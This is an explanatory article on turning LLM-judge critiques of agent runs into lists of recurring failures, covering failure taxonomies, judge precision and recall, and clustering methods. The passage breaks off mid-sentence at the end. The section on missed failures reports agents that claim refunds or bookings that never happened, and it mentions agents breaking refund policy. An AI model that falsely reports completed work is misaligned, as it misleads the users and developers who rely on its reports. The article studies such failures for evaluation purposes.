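# Turning many judge critiques of agent runs into recurring issues, for each component and for the whole system

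## Runs, critiques and recurring issues

An AI agent system is a program in which one or more language models carry out a task over many steps. They plan, call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, read the results and choose what to do next. Developers usually test such a system by giving it a few hundred tasks and counting how many it completes. They have traditionally read the logs to find out why it fails on the rest. Since 2025, a group of methods has automated much of that reading. A second language model writes a short critique of every step and every attempt, and a separate procedure condenses the critiques into a short list of recurring failures.

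The pass rate, or share of tasks completed, shows how often a system fails but is a poor guide to repairing it. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, give the example of an agent with a 14% success rate on ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations work such as diagnosing server outages. The agent might have lost track of earlier messages, invented a command or never stopped, and each problem needs a different repair. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed attempts by groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. Isolated mistakes in the first round explained less than failures to correct errors and to reach a sound joint decision. Sometimes one agent had the right answer and the group rejected it, which final accuracy does not distinguish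 from a case where no agent had the answer.

Someone could tell the two apart by reading the logs, but there is too much to read. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had experts read logs of more than 15,000 lines each. At that length, 200 attempts would produce more than three million lines.

### A report-writing system

The example here is an invented system that writes research reports. A planner splits each request into four questions, a searcher looks for sources for each, and a writer turns the findings into a report. Real research agents have a similar structure. *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 2* describes one that generates search queries, calls a search service and picks the most promising sources.

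A developer gives the system 200 different requests. Each execution of a request is a *run*, and the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and results from that run is its *trace*. (Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and also calls a trace a "transcript" or "trajectory".) The planner, the searcher and the writer are the system's *nodes*, the components that make their own model calls. *Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026) represents a trace as a list of triples, each containing a model call's input, its output and the node that made the call. Recording the node lets a developer gather everything the searcher did across all 200 runs.

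Every run contains one planner call, four searcher calls and one writer call. A *judge* is a language model prompted to assess a step or a whole run. It writes a *critique* of each call, which is a few sentences of assessment, usually with a score. Six critiques per run over 200 runs makes 1,200 step critiques. The judge also assesses each run as a whole, which adds 200 run critiques.

Run critiques are needed because a run can go wrong even when every step in it looks acceptable. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed. In the report-writing system, the planner might pose four sensible questions that overlap. The searcher answers each one well, the writer includes everything it receives, and the report repeats the same material four times.

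Here are four critiques of searcher steps, also invented, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Run | Score | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4 | The request is for 2025 sales figures, but the pages returned date from 2021 and 2022. |
| 57 | 0.5 | Relevant results, though none is less than three years old and the question concerns current regulation. |
| 131 | 0.3 | The query leaves out the year, so the results describe a superseded version of the standard. |
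| 164 | 0.7 | Good coverage overall. One source is a company press release, and its market data are out of date. |

All four critiques contain the same complaint, that the searcher returns outdated sources when the request calls for current information. This is an *issue*, a short description of a failure that recurs across critiques. Some papers call it a failure mode, a key point or a code. The issue leaves out some detail, such as the missing year, which is given as a likely cause in the critique of run 131. One critique can count towards several issues. The critique of run 164 also contains a complaint about the press release, and that complaint belongs under a different issue.

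A *pool* is the set of critiques that a method aggregates together. The searcher's 800 critiques form one pool, and the planner and the writer have pools of 200 each. Issues found in these three pools are *node-level issues*. The 200 run critiques form a fourth pool, and issues found there are *system-level issues*. Once the issues are listed, another pass over the critiques, called *matching*, identifies which issues each one expresses. Matching is needed to count how many critiques express each issue.

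Suppose matching links 96 of the 800 searcher critiques to the outdated-sources issue, and those 96 steps fall in 70 different runs. The *prevalence* of the issue is then 12% of searcher steps, or 35% of runs. Both figures are correct but give different impressions, so a prevalence figure is hard to interpret without its denominator.

### Error analysis by hand

People did this by hand before they automated it, and many still do. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) tested an automated tool with twelve practitioners and researchers, three quarters of whom relied on manual inspection in their own work.

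Software teams call the manual practice error analysis, and they adapted it from qualitative research. Husain and Shankar (2025) describe the usual form in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*. Someone who knows the domain reads traces and writes open-ended notes on whatever went wrong (open coding). The notes are then sorted into groups of similar failures (axial coding), and the annotator counts the failures in each group. The cycle repeats until new traces neither reveal new kinds of failure nor change the existing ones. Husain and Shankar advise annotating at least 30 traces unaided before looking at a language model's suggestions, and working from a pool of about 100 varied traces.

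*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends a similar routine, with about a hundred traces and roughly five to ten final themes. It also recommends recording the failure that caused the others instead of every symptom, because counting every symptom would give long runs too much weight. For example, an agent might plan to change the wrong part of a program, change it, run a test from the wrong directory and then misread the result. If the bad plan led to the later errors, the annotator records only the plan as the failure. Jarmak also recommends including some apparent successes whose results nobody checked, because a sample of only known failures can't contain any that the existing tests miss.

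The evidence for this routine is thin, as Jarmak admits. It rests on one observational study and one practitioner's method. Nobody has measured whether a hundred traces is the right number, and a hundred are too few to give a stable rate for an infrequent failure. Even so, the automated methods imitate its steps, replacing open notes with critiques, themes with issues, and the count with matching. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a partly automated tool that revises the list of failure modes while a person annotates, and rechecks earlier records for each new pattern.

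Jarmak's human annotator looks for the first failure that mattered, but a judge that assesses every step separately does not do this automatically. It may well criticise the bad plan, the misplaced change and the misread test, and all of those critiques end up in the pools.

### Fixed and induced taxonomies

Husain calls it a common mistake to write the assessment criteria before looking at any data. There is still a reasonable case for a similar approach, in which a judge checks every trace against a list of failure categories that other people have carefully worked out. A *fixed taxonomy* is a list that exists before anyone examines the system, while an *induced taxonomy* is derived from the system's own traces or critiques.

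The standard example of a fixed one is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues built the slow way. Six experts worked through 150 traces, at more than 20 hours of annotation each. Agreement between annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The finished taxonomy then served to label 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks, with a language model doing the labelling. It has fourteen failure modes in three groups:

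| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobey task specification; disobey role specification; step repetition; loss of conversation history; unaware of termination conditions |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset; fail to ask for clarification; task derailment; information withholding; ignored other agent's input; reasoning–action mismatch |
| Task verification | Premature termination; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

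MAST came from traces, so it began as an induced taxonomy, but it becomes a fixed one when someone applies it to a system that MAST's makers never saw.

The main advantage of a fixed list is that it allows comparison. Sebin and colleagues used MAST to label 310 ITBench traces from agents running on three different models. Failed runs showed an average of 2.6 distinct failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. These numbers are comparable because every trace was labeled with the same fourteen categories. If each model had been given its own induced list, the model whose list had the finest categories might have had the highest count for that reason alone.

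MAST was never presented as exhaustive. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with MAST, argues that no general list of failures could be. Some failures are specific to a role, which exists only once somebody has designed the system, and others can be identified only with knowledge of the domain. The paper's examples include a programming agent that commits to a greedy strategy, taking the best-looking option at each step, on a problem that requires dynamic programming, where the solution combines the answers to smaller subproblems. They also include a scientific derivation whose numbers are consistent but whose conclusion breaks a physical law.

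The outdated sources in the report-writing system are a failure of this kind. A judge using only MAST could correctly file them under "disobey task specification", but a developer who reads that 35% of runs disobeyed the task specification would not learn that the sources were outdated.

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues induced failure taxonomies for six domains and measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of categories two lists share by the number of distinct categories across both. The average was 0.14, roughly the score of two lists of twenty with five categories in common. Overlap rose to 0.50 when the researchers mapped the categories onto broad families of failure. The first figure may be low partly because of differences in wording and in how finely each list divides failures, since two people who name the same failures independently seldom produce the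 same list.

However, a direct comparison with MAST supports the same conclusion. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep private state. Some of their failures, such as one labelled "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in MAST. Three MAST failure modes (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset) do not arise in these teams, because they apply only to agents that share a process.

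The fixed list is still useful. In one experiment by Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, a coding agent solved 25 of 50 tasks without reviewing its work. When it paused at set points to review its recent work before submitting a fix, it solved 30 by reflecting in free text, 34 by checking against MAST and 35 by checking against an induced taxonomy. A difference of one task in a single pass over 50 is too small to show which of the last two is better. The larger gain came from having named failures to check for, whichever list they came from. The example of the developer and the dates is a better argument for induction, because it shows that a general category can be accurate and still leave the reader with no idea what to change.

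However the list is made, it should be short enough to read in a couple of minutes, specific enough to act on, and complete enough to cover every failure in the critiques. With 1,400 critiques, these requirements soon conflict. Suppose the searcher's pool also contains complaints about press releases used as evidence and about questions answered from a single page. Merging these with the complaints about outdated sources into one issue, "poor source quality", shortens the list and still covers everything, but the developer can no longer tell whether to add a date filter, block certain sites or fetch more pages. Keeping every complaint of this sort separate preserves the detail but may produce a list of sixty lines. Cutting that list to the ten most common issues makes it readable again, but drops any issue that occurred in only three of 200 runs, even if the writer invented a source in those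 runs.

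## What a judge's critique can and cannot show

Every issue on a finished list starts as something the judge wrote. If the judge reads 40 runs in which the writer invented a source and never mentions it, grouping the critiques will not reveal that failure. A complaint that the judge makes wrongly in 50 runs also looks just like a failure that happened in 50 runs. It is therefore safer to treat a critique as evidence about a run, with its own error rates. *Precision* is the share of critiques that point to a real failure, and *recall* is the share of real failures that the critiques mention.

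What a critique can show also depends on what the judge read. Yehudai and colleagues use three kinds of critique. For a step critique, the judge reads one model call and assesses qualities such as correctness, completeness and clarity. For a whole-run critique, it also assesses how the execution went and what the run finally delivered. For a checklist critique, the judge first reads only the task and lists what a successful run would have to do. It then reads the trace and decides which of those criteria the run met.

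If someone asks the report-writing system to compare the 2025 sales of three carmakers, a checklist might include "gives a figure for each carmaker". The judge would then catch a missing carmaker even if every step looked fine, but would not identify which node dropped it.

### False criticism

The best evidence on precision comes from people who graded a judge's critiques one at a time. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had judges assess every step of customer-service agents on the benchmark tau-bench and of data-science agents on DA-Code. The judges were two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B (at low and at high reasoning effort) and Qwen3-235B. For each step, a judge received only the trace up to that point. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then read the whole trace and graded each critique. On a trial batch of 15 traces, their agreement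 was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Critiques | Spot on | Right step, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

Critiques with poor reasoning do more damage in aggregation than in ordinary debugging. A developer debugging one run can check the flagged step to see what went wrong. An aggregation method works only from the critique's text, so it will assign the right step to the wrong issue. About half of these critiques were usable for aggregation as they stood.

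The rest do more harm when the judge repeats the same error, because scattered mistakes rarely add up to an issue. The prompt in Counsel included an instruction to report any inefficient or unnecessary step, which could easily produce the same complaint hundreds of times, whether or not the extra step mattered. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists several repeated errors by judges that marked phone-operating agents as failing when they had succeeded. Some judges relied on the last screenshot and overlooked earlier evidence. Some missed changes that leave no visible trace, such as a setting switched internally, and some applied a stricter standard than the benchmark's own.

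Counsel can't measure recall, because the annotators graded only the steps a judge had flagged and so did not grade failures that every judge missed. Pisupati and colleagues accepted this to save time. Grading already took 20 to 30 minutes per trace, and checking the unflagged ones would have meant repeating the judge's work. The counts can still be used to compare the three judges, since all of them assessed the same runs. GPT-OSS-120B at high effort wrote 250 spot-on critiques and Qwen3 wrote 148. Qwen3 had slightly better precision but found far fewer of the failures.

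### Missed failures

Measuring recall requires someone to read every trace in full. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labelled each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 traces as correct, neutral or wrong, and 20 models then did the same. The most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning switched on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, but it identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of traces. The two models examined most closely both leaned towards "correct" and had particular trouble with neutral steps. Neutral steps are understandably hard to label, because the value of a search often becomes clear only when the agent later uses or ignores the results.

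*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. A program generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns. A judge scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. Human reviewers read the full transcripts, including the tool calls. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, of which the automated check had captured two, or 22% (with so few problems, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%). In an overlapping batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the automated check had failed none of the conversations.

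The critiques were better than the title suggests. The automated check was not connected to the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a hard-coded rule. But the judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The judge had no category for these problems, so it scored 113 of the 114 as problems of brand voice.

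This is fairly good news for aggregation, because a method that works from the notes could recover a failure that the categories do not show. Counting the categories would instead suggest that the agent has a tone problem. But the study did not match the notes one by one against the human findings, so nobody knows how many of the real defects the notes cover.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the judge was moderately good at catching defects when the evidence was in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It caught almost nothing when the evidence was spread over the conversation, as when a customer says "confirm my order" about a proposal made three turns earlier. The test conversations contained an unusually large number of defects of this second kind, so the judge would do better on ordinary traffic. The human reviewers also missed defects.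 When two of them independently read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

Planting the failures avoids that difficulty. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, wrote a script that handles simulated customer-support requests correctly, then made 300 faulty copies of its runs by changing one thing in each. A fairly small judge, Qwen2.5-14B, checked these and 100 clean runs step by step. It flagged all 200 faults of four types, including refunds issued without an eligibility check, and none of the clean runs. When the fault was an invented promise at the end of the final reply, it flagged only 9 of 50, and detection depended on the wording. It caught one promise, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 attempts. In 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence but accepted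 it.

Mohammadi also shows that recall alone can mislead. A judge that read only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged. It had no way to detect these faults, and it flagged the original clean runs just as often, so it could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. An 8-billion-parameter judge reached a recall of 99% by flagging 397 of all 400 runs.

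Larger models also miss some kinds of failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) separated failed runs on the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench into honest failures, where the agent admits that it couldn't do the task, and false successes, where it reports a refund or a booking change that never happened. The judges, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to rate the honest failures as worse. Reviewers who looked only at the 10% of runs that the best judge rated most suspicious would find 13% of the false successes, compared with 72% if a simple classifier trained on word frequencies chose the runs. Newer models may well do better, but a list of issues based on judges like these would mostly contain failures that the agent had admitted.

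A judge that only reads text cannot check some of the agent's claims. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that can run the code, query the state of the system or look up a claim. Such a judge could check, for example, whether a refund the agent reported was actually issued.

### Judge scores and task success

Many benchmarks record whether each run succeeded, which offers a cheaper test of the judge. Yehudai and colleagues measured how well its scores predict success, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested seven combinations of benchmark, agent and model. AppWorld contains everyday chores across several apps, GAIA contains research questions, and SWE-bench contains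 software bugs to fix. These are the results with GPT-5 as the judge:

| Benchmark, agent and model | Runs | Average of step scores | Whole-run score | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, CUGA, GPT-4o | 417 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| GAIA, HAL Generalist, GPT-4.1 | 165 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| GAIA, Open Deep Research, o3 | 117 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| SWE-bench, HAL Generalist, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
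| GAIA, HAL Generalist, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 165 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| GAIA, Open Deep Research, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 165 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| tau2-bench, HAL Generalist, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

They repeated the test with OSS-120B (also called GPT-OSS-120B) as the judge. Across both judges, the values range from 0.409 to 0.890, and the whole-run score was the best predictor in 11 of the 14 pairings of judge and setting. The lowest value is for OSS-120B's step average on tau2-bench, where failed runs tended to score slightly higher than successful ones, though with 50 runs that could be chance.

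Averaging step scores can hide a fatal step, because one among twenty good ones barely changes the average. The average did best on CUGA, an agent whose components have clearly separate jobs.

A high AUC does not show that the critiques are right about what went wrong. In three of the four datasets that Fan and colleagues used, failed runs were longer than successful ones. A judge that gave lower scores to long, messy runs would get a respectable AUC on such data without correctly identifying what went wrong in any of them.

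### Checklists written from the task

The checklist scores in the table are good on AppWorld and close to chance on several other benchmarks. A checklist works when the request contains nearly everything that matters. On AppWorld, a shopping request implies the steps (read the list, find the items, add them to the cart, check out), and the generated checklists captured them.

Many tau2-bench tasks test whether the agent will refuse a request that company policy forbids. The judge writes its checklist from the request alone, so the criteria reward doing what the customer wants. If a customer demands a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the checklist might be to find the booking, cancel it and refund the fare. An agent that finds the booking but declines the refund would meet only one of these criteria, while one that breaks the policy would meet all three. Over hundreds of runs, this could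 produce an issue such as "fails to issue requested refunds", and a developer who fixed it would make the agent worse. Refusals can't fully explain the low scores on tau2-bench, since the other two methods did no better there with GPT-5.

Even without traps, models leave out requirements that people would include. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to pick the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. The judges were right 27 percentage points more often with checklists written by people than with their own. The human checklists included things that a request leaves unsaid, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly visitors. The study tested single answers rather than agent runs, but a checklist for a long task has more room for omissions.

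Comparing actual attempts may reveal requirements that a checklist misses. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a column of totals added to a spreadsheet. One agent enters formulas, and another pastes in numbers that won't update when someone edits the sheet. Both get full marks on a checklist written from the request, and the omission shows only when someone compares the two attempts. In the paper's experiment, checklists written from the task and the original spreadsheet passed 42.6% of 312 wrong outputs. The full method, which uses attempts to repair the checklist, passed 29.5%. But repair changed only 58 of 302 checklists, and the full method also had access to the correct solution, which probably explains much of the gain.

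When good attempts fail a criterion, RubricCraft treats that criterion as a defect in the checklist. Aggregating critiques makes such defects easier to see, because an unfair criterion that nearly every run fails will appear as the most common issue. A developer who finds an issue in almost every run should check the criterion before checking the agent.

### The choice of judge

Different judges can produce different lists of issues from the same runs. Yehudai and colleagues compared the issues that came from GPT-5's critiques with those from OSS-120B's. GPT-5's issues were more specific and longer, averaging 130 characters compared with 67 for OSS-120B's. OSS-120B's list included entries like "Misused tool arguments or invoked the wrong tool", which could apply to almost any agent. One of GPT-5's issues was specific enough for a developer to act on. It described SQL queries that broke because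 the agent had failed to remap aliases when combining parts of a query.

The judges also emphasised different failures. OSS-120B's issues were more often about operations, such as redundant searches, while GPT-5's were more often about faulty logic and results the agent had not verified. The issues were compared after aggregation, so that step may have added to the difference. Aggregation could hardly have removed the difference, since a summary can't restore a detail that the critique left out.

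Anyone who changes judges between two versions of an agent may therefore mistake a difference between the judges for a change in the agent. The software that runs the judge can also affect its verdicts. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model on a newer version of that software, the judge flagged 23 of the 100 clean runs instead of 33.

Several judges might seem better than one, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would have been expected. The panel's majority vote was about as accurate as its best single judge on these questions, and less accurate than the best single judge on two other sets. The number of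 independent votes that a panel is worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for judges that choose between two answers, where ten were worth about 3.5. Neither study used agent runs.

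Asking one judge repeatedly has the same limitation. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from the 14-billion-parameter judge, and the vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. In 32 of those cases, none of the three answers flagged the run. Flagging a run when at least one answer flagged it raised recall on these promises to 36%, with 2% of clean runs also flagged. This rule is closer to what is useful for aggregation, since a pool can keep every critique without taking a vote.

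### When uneven detection reverses a ranking

A judge catches some kinds of failure much more often than others, so the counts on a list of issues can be in the wrong order. If it caught 30% of every kind, the counts would be too low but their order would be about right. Suppose that in 200 runs of the report-writing system, the writer makes a claim that no source supports in 40 runs and leaves out a requested table in 15. The judge catches 20% of the unsupported claims, which read as smoothly as the supported ones, and 90% of the missing tables. It writes one critique for each failure it catches.

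| Failure | Runs affected | Share caught | Expected critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Missing table | 15 | 90% | 13.5 |

The missing table now ranks above a failure that is more than two and a half times as common. False criticism can distort the order further. If the judge wrongly complains about the report's tone in 10% of runs, that adds 20 critiques and puts a nonexistent issue at the top of the list.

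More runs don't help with this. With 200 runs, there is about a one in fifty chance that luck puts the unsupported claims ahead of the missing tables. With 2,000 runs, the expected counts are 80 for unsupported claims and 135 for missing tables, and that chance practically disappears. The extra runs reduce the random error in both counts, but the judge still misses the same share of each problem, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong order. Dividing each count by the share the judge catches would correct the order, but someone has to read a sample of the runs to learn those shares, including some in which the judge found nothing wrong.

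## Grouping critiques by similarity

One way to turn a pool of critiques into issues is to group similar critiques and name each group. This takes little compute, because a program can compare texts numerically and call a language model only for the harder steps. But someone first has to decide when two critiques describe the same failure.

### When two failures are the same

Suppose the writer in the report-writing system now has to save each report as a file, which can take several calls. Here are three invented critiques of runs that produced no file:

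| Run | Critique |
|---|---|
| 23 | The report is complete, but the writer ends the run without saving it. No file was delivered. |
| 88 | The writer ends the run after its attempt to save the report returns an error. No file was delivered. |
| 140 | Every attempt to save the report returns an error, because the output folder does not exist. |

Grouping by wording would put the critique of run 88 with both of the others, because it shares a sentence with one and most of a clause with the other. Grouping by outcome would put all three together, because no run delivered a file. Grouping by cause would separate run 23, where the writer never tried to save, from runs 88 and 140, where it tried and the save failed.

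Grouping critiques by whether the same repair would fix them is harder. An instruction to save before finishing would probably fix run 23, and creating the folder would fix run 140. The critique of run 88 doesn't give the reason for the error, so a reader can't tell whether the folder was missing there too. One repair can also cover two causes. If the program didn't let a run end until a file existed, the writer would have to save in run 23 and try again in run 88.

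*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that never exported a CSV file after a data analysis and one that never exported a JSON file after a database query. It treats these as the same failure because in both cases the agent did the work but didn't deliver it. A failed write is a different failure because it needs a different correction.

For a developer who wants to fix something, cause is usually the best grouping criterion that a critique can support. However, the Counsel study found that judges often get the cause wrong. Grouping by cause would misplace those critiques, while grouping by outcome might still place them correctly.

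Grouping by outcome is reasonable when there is a reliable record of the outcome. *OmicsBench* (2026) tests agents on long bioinformatics analyses and has an answer key for every subtask, so it groups failed attempts by how the submitted answer differed from the key. In the most common group, agents submitted more than the subtask required, such as a fixed number of top genes for every group.

### From critiques to clusters

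Most methods have four steps. They shorten each critique, convert it to numbers, cluster the numbers and name the clusters.

Shortening critiques removes material that can make two critiques of the same failure look different, such as praise, other complaints and details of the task. In CLEAR, Yehudai and colleagues used a language model to reduce each critique to a brief, well-formed sentence. The judge in *OmicsBench* rewrote each description of a failure without mentioning the particular task. The critique of run 140 might become "saving failed because the target folder did not exist", which could apply to a report, a spreadsheet or a program.

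An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. *Cosine similarity* treats each list as an arrow and compares the directions of two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| is the length of arrow a. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

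Three kinds of algorithm can then form the groups:

- *K-means* needs the number of groups, k, in advance. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each critique to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its critiques, and repeats until the assignments settle. Every critique ends up in a group, even one that resembles nothing else in the pool.
- *Agglomerative clustering* starts with each critique on its own and keeps merging the two closest groups until none are close enough. "Closest" can mean the distance between the two nearest members (single linkage) or the average distance over all pairs (average linkage).
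- *Density clustering* looks for regions where many critiques lie close together and leaves the others out as *noise*. HDBSCAN is a common version, and it doesn't need the number of groups in advance.

The share of items that clustering leaves unassigned varies widely. In *OmicsBench*, the twelve named clusters cover only 42% of failed attempts, and most of the rest were one-off failures. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes that three AI scribes wrote from medical consultations, and its clustering left only 55 of 618 confirmed errors (9%) unassigned. Consultation notes may go wrong in fewer ways than bioinformatics analyses.

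*AgentCompass* (Kartik, Sapra and colleagues, 2025) returns some of the noise to the clusters. An error joins its best-fitting cluster if the estimated probability that it belongs there is above a set value. This raises coverage but makes the clusters less uniform. The remaining noise still needs some attention, because a failure that happened once may be the most serious in the pool.

In the last step, a language model usually reads a few texts near the centre of each cluster and writes a name and a definition. Those texts may not represent the cluster's edges. The largest cluster in *One note in three* contains 111 errors about allergies and medication. Its label describes omissions, but 20 of the errors came from a search for invented content. One note gives half the paracetamol dose that the clinician prescribed. Another records an aspirin allergy, although the patient's answer to the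 allergy question was inaudible. These errors share a subject but probably need different repairs.

### Key point analysis

Researchers at IBM developed much of this approach in 2020 for arguments and survey comments. Their method, *key point analysis*, produces a short list of points with the number of comments that match each one.

The first version, in *From Arguments to Key Points* (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020), needed an expert to write the key points. A professional debater wrote up to seven for each side of 28 controversial topics, without seeing the arguments that members of the public had written. Annotators then compared 6,568 of those arguments with the key points. The key points covered 72.5% of the arguments, and 4.7% matched none.

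The other 22.8% were ambiguous, because no more than 60% of the annotators chose the same answer. One of these arguments was that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views push their agenda on their children. Some annotators matched it to the point that homeschools are impossible to regulate, and others to the point that parents aren't qualified to teach. If people disagree this often when matching short arguments to a carefully written list, it is unrealistic to expect one correct grouping of several hundred critiques.

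Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, replaced the expert with a procedure that picks key points from the comments themselves:

1. Collect short, single-sentence comments that a model rates as well written. These are the candidates, and they make up about a fifth of the comments.
2. Score every comment against every candidate, and assign each comment to its best candidate if the score is above a threshold.
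3. Rank the candidates by how many comments they attracted. Working down the list, remove any candidate that matches a higher-ranked one with a score above the threshold.
4. Assign the removed candidates and their comments to the candidates that remain, and rank the list again.

The score in step 2 comes from a trained model and is not a cosine similarity. The researchers trained the model on pairs of arguments and key points labelled by people, so it learned from human judgments what counts as the same point. *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (2026) similarly instructs annotators to match an argument to a key point that makes the same claim in different words, but not to one that is merely related.

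The right threshold depended on how broad the pool of comments was. A threshold of 0.856 worked for debates and for a survey about the city of Austin. On product reviews, where each pool covered one feature of one product, it put around 90% of the comments under a single key point for most products, so Bar-Haim and colleagues raised it by hand to 0.999. The searcher's critiques in the report-writing system are also a narrow pool, since they all concern searches, so a threshold that suits whole-run critiques could easily be too low for them.

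A key point chosen from existing comments can also include details that the comments matched to it don't mention. The top key point in the Austin survey was "Consider a monorail system to help traffic congestion", but the comments that matched it best complained about traffic and didn't mention a monorail. A list of agent issues made this way could present a detail from one run as common to all of them.

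On the reviews, the most common matching error was pairing a comment with a key point that expressed the opposite opinion. The same error can happen with critiques, because "the sources are up to date" and "the sources are out of date" share most of their words. Yehudai and colleagues leave out critiques with a perfect score when they look for issues, which removes some of the praise, but a critique with a score of 0.7 may still contain both praise and complaint.

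They applied key point analysis to shortened critiques and compared it with a version in which a language model writes the issues. Key point analysis, the older method, produced issues closer to the wording of individual critiques. *Enhancing Argument Summarization* (2024) instead clusters the arguments first, then uses a matching model to pick the most representative one in each cluster. It still takes its key points from existing text, and they were often long.

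### Clusters that follow the subject

Much of a critique describes the task, and an embedding represents the whole text. Critiques can therefore cluster by what the agent was working on instead of how it failed.

In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), pairs of agents tried to solve puzzles by conversation, with each agent seeing only part of the puzzle. A language model described what went wrong in 700 failed conversations between two copies of the same model. The researchers converted these descriptions to numbers with TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in one description and the rarer it is in the others. They then grouped the descriptions with k-means. They chose sixteen clusters because this was the smallest number at which each cluster was dominated by a single family of puzzles, a rule that favours grouping by type of puzzle.

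Ten of the sixteen names describe a check the agents failed to make. One cluster contains 109 conversations in which agents moved without confirming a layout, mostly in one puzzle. Another contains 48 in which they failed to confirm the wall layout, mostly in a different puzzle. An instruction to confirm the layout first might help with both, so a developer could reasonably treat them as one issue.

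The researchers banned general words such as "verify" and "communicate" from the cluster names because they worried that a language model would give different clusters the same vague label. One name contains "verify" anyway. The ban made the names more concrete, but a naming rule can't merge two clusters that contain the same failure. In the end, they sorted the sixteen clusters by hand into four stages of conversation.

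A better remedy is to change the text before embedding it. *ProbeLLM* (2026), the predecessor of ProbeAgent, deals with single answers from language models. Embedding only the question tended to group failures by topic, so ProbeLLM adds signs of the failure to the text, such as the model's answer and the result of checking it.

### ProbeAgent's grouping method

ProbeAgent goes further and builds the text almost entirely from the diagnosis. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads each failed run and explains every error it finds. The method then joins five parts of the explanation: a summary, the cause, the corrective action, the trigger (the condition in the task under which the error arises) and the stage of the task. (ProbeAgent also builds new tasks to test whether an error recurs, but the grouping doesn't depend on them.) For run 23, the text might read:

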